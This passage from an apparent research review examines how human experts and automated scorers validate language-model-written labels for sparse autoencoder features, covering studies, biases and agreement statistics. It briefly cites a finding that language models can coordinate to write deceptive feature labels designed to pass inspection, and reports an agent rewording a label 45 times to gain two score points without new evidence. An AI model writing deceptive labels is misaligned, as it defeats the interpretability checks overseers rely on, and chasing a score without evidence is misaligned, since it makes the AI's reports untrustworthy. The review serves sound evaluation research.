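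A wrong prediction does not prove that the label is wrong. The person may not know what a ground beetle looks like, or may read a vague label differently from its author. The feature may also have no clear pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise a similar problem for automated tests, in which language models predict activations from labels. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, they argue that the results make it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

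Correct predictions can also mislead, because an annotator with a useless label will still be right half the time when there is only one pair of texts per feature. *SAEExplainer* uses one pair, so its scores describe whole collections of labels and can't be used to identify the bad ones. Ten pairs per feature would be much more informative, since an annotator who guesses has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right.

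Researchers could measure approval and usefulness together by asking people to accept or reject a label and then to make predictions with it. The labels of interest would be those that people accept but cannot use. SAEExplainer's training already provides some of the material. It produces pairs of labels for the same feature, written by the same model in much the same style, where one label was clearly better at producing texts that activate the feature. The worse label need only score 15% lower, so many of the worse labels are probably not false. But a researcher could select those whose texts produced no activation at all, check them on fresh text, and then see how many of them people approve.

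## Expert review of labels written by language models

Few studies have recorded how interpretability researchers decide in practice whether to trust a feature label. In the most detailed one, Kim and colleagues asked three experts to diagnose the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The experts used DECODE, a program that shows a feature's activating examples, labels and scores on one screen. The study had no deliberately false labels, so the experts' mistakes can be identified only by comparing their diagnoses with an answer key that the researchers made afterwards.

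### Three experts and 16,384 features

The three experts (P1, P2 and P3) had one to three years of experience in interpretability. After a half-hour tutorial, each spent about two hours sorting features into five diagnoses.

For each feature, experts could read activating examples from four bands of activation strength, from weak to strong. Three language models had each written a label for the feature. DECODE grouped similar phrases from the three labels into clusters so that an expert could see where the models agreed. It also showed each label's scores on fuzzing, detection and a third test, which compares the label's meaning with that of the texts.

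The experts worked in three stages. First, they compared pairs of similar features. P1 found one feature that activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that activated only on "state", a word that seemed to be missing from the first. The labels were accurate, and P1 could see the problem only by reading the two features side by side. In the second stage, the experts decided whether the labels for each remaining feature matched its examples. In the third, they returned to the features whose labels they had rejected and looked for the cause.

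| Diagnosis | Meaning | Diagnosed by hand (P1, P2, P3) | Final total (P1, P2, P3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26, 16, 14 | 57; 18; 42 |
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | 41, 40, 61 | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared word form | 3, 6, 4 | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 2, 3, 2 | 731; 243; 590 |
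| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16, 20, 25 | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |

Excluding incoherent splitting, the experts approved the labels of 58% to 66% of the features they diagnosed by hand, so they did not automatically accept every label.

A classifier then learned from each expert's choices and diagnosed all the other features. The large totals are therefore extrapolations, some from very few examples. P2's total of 1,187 features with missed syntax, for instance, is based on six.

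### What the experts caught

Kim and colleagues made an answer key for the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. They compared the experts with a rule that used only automated measures, such as the label scores. The table shows the share of features in each category that the rule and the experts diagnosed correctly.

| Correct diagnosis | Score-only rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
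| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The rule classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts recognised 67–87% of them as noisy, so they approved labels for at most 13–33%. This is the closest available figure to a false acceptance rate for expert reviewers, but it is only an upper limit and covers only one kind of fault.

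The experts' figures of 67–87% appear to include the classifier's diagnoses as well as their own. Each expert diagnosed between 85 and 106 of the 233 features by hand, and the classifier diagnosed the rest. The rate for the experts' own diagnoses could be higher or lower.

The experts were also stricter than the rule, rejecting or misclassifying 25–45% of the features that the answer key counted as well explained, compared with 16% for the rule. But strictness alone does not seem to explain why they caught so many more noisy features. The rule's sensitivity, *d*′, works out to 0.79. An expert in the middle of both ranges would approve 65% of the well-explained features and at most 23% of the noisy ones, for a *d*′ of at least 1.12.

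The rule was also easy to beat. At DECODE's default setting, it passes a feature's labels if their average score is above 0.35, even though guessing would score 0.5. A higher threshold would have let fewer noisy features through but rejected more sound labels.

Kim and colleagues summarise overall performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses. The experts' own diagnoses scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. The classifiers' diagnoses scored between 0.23 and 0.29, which lowered the experts' complete results to between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the rule's 0.36. Every diagnosis counts equally, so two fifths of the score depends on the 27 features with missed syntax or missed context. The classifiers' scores are also low partly because DECODE deliberately sends ambiguous features to the experts.

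The researchers recommend pooling judgements because combining all three experts raised macro-F1 to 0.62, but each expert had scored about that alone on the features they inspected. Most of the improvement came from replacing a classifier's guesses with the judgements of experts who had looked at the features, which corrected a net 158 diagnoses across the three sessions. Majority voting corrected only nine more. Only 33 features had diagnoses from two or three experts, so the study provides little evidence about whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed.

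### The answer key

One of DECODE's creators and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, separately diagnosed the 233 features from the evidence on the screen. The creator consulted the model's reason for each diagnosis before settling the final answer, but could not see the experts' diagnoses. The work took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. Kim and colleagues describe the result as the creator's interpretation of the categories, not as the truth.

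This procedure may have brought plausibility bias into the answer key. Suppose a feature is noisy, but the model writes a persuasive account of what its examples have in common. If the author accepts this account, the key will list the feature as well explained, and an expert who correctly calls it noisy will lose a mark. This could explain some of the experts' apparent strictness. But if the experts were persuaded by the same pattern as the author, their mistake would count as a correct answer. The author diagnosed the features before reading the model's reasons, which gave some protection, but it is unclear how often the author's view changed after reading them.

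The author and the experts could also both miss labels that were too broad, because the screen showed texts that activated a feature but no similar texts that did not. Only the automated scores tested for this, and they used random texts, which rarely resemble the activating ones. P1 disregarded the scores, P3 said they had little influence, and P2 consulted them but kept the original judgement every time. The label "animals" for a feature that responds only to dogs could therefore have been accepted by the experts and marked correct in the answer key. P3 asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature activated, which would have exposed such a label.

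P3 also said surface patterns, such as a shared word ending, were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Marks and colleagues' annotators had the same difficulty when they described features by topic and ignored grammar.

### Looking at the evidence first

Unlike the other two experts, P2 read the clusters of machine-written phrases before the examples. For one feature, the main cluster was about things that are "missing". P2 searched the examples for this idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. P2 returned to the feature in the third stage and noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words. P2 then approved the labels. P2 reversed two other rejections in a similar way.

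Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person considers. But in each case anchoring had led P2 to reject a good label, whereas plausibility bias would lead a reviewer to approve a bad one.

Only the features that an expert rejected in the second stage were reviewed again. If reading the explanations first also persuaded P2 to approve some false labels, the procedure would have been unlikely to reveal those errors. The three reversals show that the order of reading can matter, but not that reading the explanations first mainly makes reviewers too strict.

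Kim and colleagues saw no anchoring in the work of P1 and P3, who each formed their own idea of a feature before consulting the clusters. They recommend that review software enforce this order, so that reviewers use the machine's explanation to test an idea they already have. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from one person, who may have differed from P1 and P3 in many ways. DECODE does not follow this advice in the first stage, where it displays the highest-scoring label above each feature's examples to give the expert a starting point.

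Evidence-first review also offers the least protection when a feature has no obvious pattern. The reviewer then has no idea of their own to compare with the label, and the explainer is most likely to invent something. P1 could find no pattern in the examples for one feature and borrowed an idea, "careful examination of records", from the clusters. P1 rejected the labels only after checking the examples again and finding several mismatches.

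*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) first used independent review, then replaced it to save work. In the independent review, three psychologists and a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists approved 138 features after discussing their disagreements. The model approved 286, of which the psychologists had rejected 183 (64%). In the later procedure, a psychologist starts from the model's decisions and sends only uncertain cases to a panel of three. A psychologist who sees the model's approval first may reject fewer features, and the independent judgements would be a good baseline for testing this.

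### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed labels more slowly and with better tools. As part of the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, they examined the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the method that Paulo and colleagues described. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be at most two short sentences long, stay accurate in unusual cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

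Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow or too broad | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes inputs when the feature mainly affects output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Accurate but unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about times in event announcements |
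| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u" |

Only the two factually wrong labels come close to confabulation. They make up 4% of the sample, but with 50 labels the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%. The headline figure of 38% could likewise be from about 26% to 52%, and it depends heavily on the standard for passing a label. The seven labels that missed a feature's effect on output may have described its inputs correctly, so a reviewer who wanted to know only what activates the feature could reasonably have passed them.

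Three labels failed only because of their wording. People who use labels have good reason to want readable ones, but requiring readability makes approval depend on style as well as accuracy. A fluent label is more likely to be approved than a clumsy one that makes the same claim, even if the reviewer judges accuracy perfectly. A study of plausibility bias would have to ask reviewers about accuracy and readability separately.

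Parkhamchuk and Payne were looking for Delphi's failures, and they had a human-written explanation of each feature for comparison. Their review shows that people can find many faults under these conditions. It does not give a false acceptance rate, which would require an independent check of the 31 labels that passed.

### Careful labels with low scores

In the same project, human experts wrote their own labels using Neuronpedia. They could try new prompts and strengthen or weaken a feature while the model generated text. For 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne scored the experts' labels, Delphi's labels, and labels written by an agent. The agent was a language model with similar tools that could test and revise its labels.

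| Measure | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection and 16 points behind on the average. (The summary at the top of the post makes the difference look larger than the average does, because it sets the experts' detection score beside the other methods' averages.)

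Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better but that the scorer could not use them. A feature's strongest examples often look tidy, but the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. The experts added qualifications to cover this range, and the scorer seems to have handled them poorly.

One pair of labels supports this reading. An expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label was the phrase "so far". Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a careful scorer should have recognised the "so far" texts with either one. Yet Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection and the expert's only 59%. The expert's label could have scored so low only if the test contained many inactive texts with "thus far" or "to date", which seems unlikely, or if the scorer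 applied the label badly.

The embedding scores support the same conclusion. The experts were less than two points behind on this test, which compares meanings by calculation, without using a language model to apply the label. The test is coarse, however, because a label with roughly the right topic can score well.

Some of the expert labels were bound to score lower on detection than Delphi's because they described a feature's effect on output, which is little help in detection even when the description is accurate. For the feature that anticipates words about applications, the expert label was about the next word and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%.

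Still, some of the experts' labels may have been worse. The claim that they were better rests on the five criteria the experts had been trying to meet. Another of their labels, about grammatical words in non-standard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, and the post reports only that it did well in manual testing. Measuring precision and recall on fresh text, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 neurons, would show which labels were more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the labels for Delphi and the agent and did all the scoring, so labels in its own style may have been easier for it to use.

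Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean description, though they call their evidence for this weak. The experts' results add little to it, since labels that score 16 points below the others are not near a shared ceiling. The spread of each feature's activations over different tokens supports the idea better. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% when at least half of the feature's activations fell on one token, and 76.7% when no token accounted for a tenth of them. However, each group contained only five features, and labels about single words may simply be easier for the scorer to apply.

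Whatever the cause, a reviewer who uses these scores to settle doubts will tend to prefer short, simple labels. Improving the wording can also become a goal in itself. In one run, the agent reworded a label 45 times trying to gain two points, and gathered no new evidence about the feature.

### A hundred disagreements

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained a language model to describe SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label and scored it from 0 to 1. A review of 100 descriptions that scored 0 shows how often the Neuronpedia label was faulty.

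| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| The Neuronpedia label was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The new description was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature activates too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged the match | 11% |

One feature activated on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described it as responding to technical terms for computational or algorithmic processes, while the new description said comparisons and contrasts. The Neuronpedia label is fluent and specific but false, and the researchers had been treating labels from the same source as correct.

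The 43.5% covers only cases where the two descriptions had nothing in common. Bad labels are bound to be more frequent there, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of Neuronpedia's labels are bad. The test set had 1,550 features, and 100 zeros among them would be 6.5%. The new descriptions scored about 0.76 on average, so at most 24% can have scored 0. If 43.5% of all the zeros came from bad labels, comparing the descriptions would have exposed bad labels for roughly 3% to 10% of the features.

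That range leaves out any bad labels whose mistakes appear in both descriptions. The new model was trained on Neuronpedia's labels and may repeat some of their mistakes, such as describing a feature too broadly. The 43.5% also includes labels that were only partly wrong. The people who judged which description was wrong had built the new model, so they had some reason to blame the Neuronpedia label in doubtful cases.

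### Reviews of selected features

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a language model's scores for possible next tokens into features, each associated with a group of tokens. A language model wrote short labels for these groups. One of the researchers then checked the 99 labels in the paper's figures by hand, asking whether each label described its tokens and whether the feature supported the figure's point.

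The auditor found 85 labels readable but only 66 on target, so at least 19 readable labels did not support the figure. In one example, the model was completing a sentence about a jury's verdict. A feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score of "guilty". A label about happiness would describe this feature's tokens correctly but would not help explain the verdict. Someone who checked only whether the label fitted the tokens would have approved it and might then have read meaning into its place in the figure.

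He and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the same features without seeing the labels or the claims in the figures. It agreed with the auditor on 81.8% of them, and where they differed, it usually called the feature coherent. The auditor was therefore the stricter of the two, which suggests that reading the labels did not make the auditor too generous. This is only a hint, since a language model and a person may differ for many other reasons.

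In *Less is Enough* (2026), GPT-4o-mini selected features that seemed relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic text. Two graduate students then checked 100 of the selected features for each task and confirmed 84–86%, counting a feature as confirmed only if both agreed. But the model had already selected every feature they saw, and they saw the same kind of top examples as the model had. The confirmation rate would be much more informative if the sample had also included features that the model rejected. The students' approval would be good evidence of relevance if they had confirmed only 10% of those, but very weak evidence if they had confirmed 80%.

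### Planting false labels

A brief literature search in October 2026 also found no study that mixed confabulated labels with true ones and had experts review them, though one may exist.

Some researchers have made labels for other purposes that would also be suitable for testing experts. *Less is Enough* deliberately altered feature summaries to see how errors would affect its results, but it gave them to its automated system and did not test the students with them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lermen, Dziemian and Antolín, which found that language models can coordinate to write deceptive feature labels. Because such labels are designed to pass inspection, they would be a hard test for experts.

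Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a reviewer accepted 75% of fluent false labels and 45% of clumsy ones, measuring the difference to within 10 percentage points would take about 167 false labels in each wording. An equal number of sound labels would bring the total to 668. Experts in DECODE's second stage took 45 to 56 seconds per feature. At that speed, the review would take about nine hours, which several experts could share. It would cost around $650 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid. Preparing the labels and confirming on fresh text that the false ones are false would probably take much longer than the review.

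The experts would also have to know, or would soon guess, that some labels were false. People who expect planted errors look harder for them than they do in ordinary work, so the experiment would probably underestimate how many false labels experts accept.

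## Human reviewers compared with automated scorers

Human review corrects an automated scorer's mistakes only where people make different ones. Suppose a scorer passes 30% of false labels and a reviewer also accepts 30% of them. If their errors are independent, 9% of false labels get past both. If they err on exactly the same labels, 30% do, and the review adds nothing. In general, for false acceptance rates *a* and *b*, the share that gets past both is

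*ab* + *φ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *φ* is the correlation between the two sets of errors. With *φ* = 0.5, the share in this example is 19.5%.

Human reviewers and automated scorers sometimes disagree about labels. Kim and colleagues' experts recognised most noisy features, while a rule based only on scores identified 10% of them. Parkhamchuk and Payne's scorer gave low scores to labels that experts had written carefully. Neither study measured the precision and recall of the disputed labels on fresh text, so we cannot tell whether the experts or the scorers were right.

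### Explanations that sway machine judges

Language models now often act as judges, approving or rejecting other models' answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations affect these judges' verdicts. The researchers gave 14 models questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer. The judges had the image, so they could check the answer themselves.

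GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. It also wrote the explanations, most of them 80 to 100 words long. Some were plain justifications, some were the reasoning it had produced along with the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats. The table shows how often the judges accepted the answers, averaged over the 14 models.

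| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |
| Generic text that fits any question | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 25.5% | 46.0% |

Acceptance rose only when the text supported the answer. Generic text did not raise it, so the presence of an explanation alone is not the cause. Reasoning about a different question lowered acceptance sharply, although people found it fairly readable. The image, question and answer are the same in every row, so harder questions or worse answers cannot explain these differences.

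The effect Cai and colleagues measured is close to plausibility bias but not identical to it. They did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same explanation, so they measured the effect of coherent support, not of good writing. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the rise in acceptance of wrong answers.

The judges resembled Reviewer A in the earlier example, who approved fluent labels more readily whether or not they were correct. Plain justifications shifted the average criterion by 0.39 standard deviations towards acceptance, with no clear change in *d*′. The judges also accepted more right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and did not reflect most of the effect.

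Cai and colleagues found a larger drop on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the wrong answer, rejection fell to 50.3%. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On a set of easy questions, they were right 93% of the time on their own, but persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

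The effect of explanations varied a lot between models. On the main set, explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were included. The researchers ran the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these models might be less susceptible with more reasoning. Telling the judges to be conservative helped some a great deal and others not at all.

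In the study by Cai and colleagues, four people rated the quality of the questions, reference answers and explanations in a sample of 60 items. They gave the reasoning and the persuasive arguments an average of 4.54 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 1.92 for the generic and mismatched texts. These ratings confirm that the explanations look plausible to people, but the study did not test whether they sway people into accepting more wrong answers.

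The closest human result comes from Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, where one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. The tasks were very different from those given to automated scorers, and the human figures were imprecise, so people may be just as easy to mislead as the scorers, even though this result might suggest they are harder to mislead.

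This problem affects scorers less directly when they use a label to predict activations, because they do not have to approve the label. It matters more when a language model reviews labels, as Qwen3 did in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, or writes reasons for a human reviewer to read.

### Correct predictions without the explanation

A scorer can also predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. In their simulatability tests, language models, instead of people, predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography.

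The classifier got half of the test items right and half wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match it only 50% of the time. Yet simulators that received only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7 on 100 items, even a simulator that matched all 50 correct answers would have to repeat 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes.

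The simulators had no information about the classifier's tendencies, so many of the shared mistakes probably came from misleading texts. For example, a surgeon's biography may read like any other physician's, and a person might well choose the same wrong profession as a model.

Explanations raised the scores slightly for three of the four simulators and lowered them for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The scores also did little to separate good explanations from bad ones. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712.

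An obvious remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out which class is which, but the explanation can reveal this. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". Although it contains nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions, it outscored every other concept-based method they tested.

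They used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and do not claim that the simulators ignored explanations altogether. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge is less useful.

This shortcut works less well for feature labels, because general knowledge is not enough to predict whether an arbitrary feature activates on an excerpt. When Chen shuffled the labels among features, the scorer's predictions became almost uncorrelated with the activations. However, the test items can still reveal the answer, for example when the token to be marked is usually in the middle. A person taking the same test could pick up the same cue, so a good human score would not show that the label was right either.

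*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an older study, compared people and a language model as predictors. GPT-4 predicted how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. For each question, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the small model's answers, either alone or with explanations. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved its predictions.

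GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and measured GPT-4's prediction error, which is 0 for perfect predictions. The error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when they described roughly how the formula worked, and to 0.16 when they gave its exact weights.

Mills and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with ten people on 1,848 prompts. Like GPT-4, the people were not clearly helped overall by any kind of explanation. Mills and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-4 as a predictor, but it is weak evidence that people and GPT-4 respond to explanations in the same way, because any two readers who gained nothing from the explanations would produce the same result.

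Some explanations helped people but not GPT-4 on questions about hiring, where GPT-4's error was already about 0.02 without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every task. Poché and colleagues' results suggest that newer simulators also gain little from explanations, but their experiments did not include people.

### Agreement as validation

Researchers often defend an automated scorer by showing that people agree with it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *C²R* for a new method of training SAEs. Their scorer, GPT-5-mini, used each label to predict which of 15 excerpts activated the feature. Three annotators repeated the whole process for 30 features, each reading activating examples, writing their own one-sentence labels and using them to make 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, and their feature scores correlated with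 GPT-5-mini's at 0.74.

These results suggest that GPT-5-mini is a good substitute for the annotators, but they don't show that either was right. Across a wider sample of features from the same SAEs, GPT-5-mini's predictions were correct about 92% of the time. If that also holds for the 30 features, it made about 36 errors in 450 yes-or-no predictions. A typical annotator disagreed with it on only 12 predictions, so even if the annotator was right all 12 times, they repeated at least 24 of the 36 errors. The table shows one possibility, in which GPT-5-mini and the annotator were each right in half of the 12 disagreements.

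| | Scorer right | Scorer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 408 | 6 | 414 |
| Person wrong | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 414 | 36 | 450 |

If two predictors are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on 85% of the excerpts and both be wrong on only about 3 excerpts. The observed agreement of 97.3% is therefore a sign of shared errors. The two must have shared some errors unless GPT-5-mini was right on at least 97.3% of the excerpts for these 30 features.

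Fluent labels cannot have caused the annotators' errors, because the annotators wrote their own labels. The examples may have misled both the annotators and the automated system, or the features may have exceptions that no short label would cover. Some of these errors are useful to a scorer, because predictions from a faulty label should fail and correctly lower its score. But an annotator who makes the same wrong predictions from the same examples adds little evidence about whether a label is true.

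Agreement is also higher when most answers are the same. Suppose a person and a scorer each approve 95% of labels at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the labels without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In this example *κ* is zero. It would be much higher for Jin and colleagues' result. If a third of their excerpts activated the feature, and people and GPT-5-mini each answered "yes" a third of the time, chance agreement would be 56% and *κ* about 0.94. But *κ* corrects only for how often each rater answers "yes" or "no", and it still counts a shared error as agreement.

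The match rate also does not correct for easy items. In an example that Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round or circular shapes, and nine of the 15 excerpts contain no word for such a shape. Almost anyone would reject those nine, and each rejection raises the match rate. One of the other six, about the "eleventh round" of a 2020 competition, does test whether the feature responds to the shape or just to the word.

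Easy excerpts affect the correlation of 0.74 less, because they raise every feature's score by about the same amount. But the correlation is based on only 30 features, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. Shared errors can also raise it, because a feature that misleads both the person and the scorer gets a low score from both. Jin and colleagues also rescored the labels with GPT-5 and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5-mini's scores. This is a weaker check than human review if two models from one developer tend to make similar mistakes.

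*From Input to Output* reduces the problem of identical answers by sampling features with low, middle and high automated scores. But its annotators rated how plausible the interpretations were, so if the system passed a false interpretation that the annotators found plausible, the study would count this as a success.

### Comparing errors directly

Paulo and Belrose compared people with a language model on a task that has a correct answer and needs no label. The reader must find which of five excerpts does not activate the feature. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Features that were easy for people were usually easy for the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and people did better than the model on most features.

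That correlation shows that people and the model had trouble with the same features, but not that they chose the same wrong excerpts. If two readers are both wrong and choose independently, they pick the same wrong excerpt about a quarter of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that the same excerpts misled both readers. Researchers could calculate the actual rate from the individual answers in a test like this one.

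Tian and colleagues come closest to measuring shared errors against real activations. A language model wrote texts to resemble a feature's activating examples, and each text that failed to activate the feature was in effect a wrong prediction by the model. Annotators could barely tell these texts from ones that did activate the feature, so they would have caught few of the model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' experts were much better at recognising noisy features, perhaps because they could see that the examples had nothing in common. Tian and colleagues' annotators saw coherent examples and no sign of the exceptions. Human reviewers may therefore help most when a label clashes with the examples shown, and least when the examples themselves are misleading.

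To measure whether reviewers and scorers make independent errors, researchers would need to give both the same labels and use measured activations to decide which labels are false. The most useful figure would be the share of false labels passed by the scorer that the reviewer also accepts. Suppose there are 100 false labels, the scorer passes 50 of them, and the reviewer accepts 30. If the errors are independent, the reviewer will accept about 15 of the 50 that the scorer passed, or 30%. If the reviewer accepts 25 of them, the rate is 50%, and the reviewer performs worst on the labels that the scorer wrongly passed. This corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.44 in the formula at the start of this section. The margin of error on the 50% would be about 14 points, so 100 false labels would be just enough to tell the two cases apart.

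The activations would have to come from fresh text that includes near misses. Otherwise the answer key could mark overly broad labels as correct, and if the reviewer and the scorer both accepted one, their error would be counted as a correct answer. The study would also need to include sound labels, because a reviewer who rejected every label would be useless but would share none of the scorer's false acceptances.
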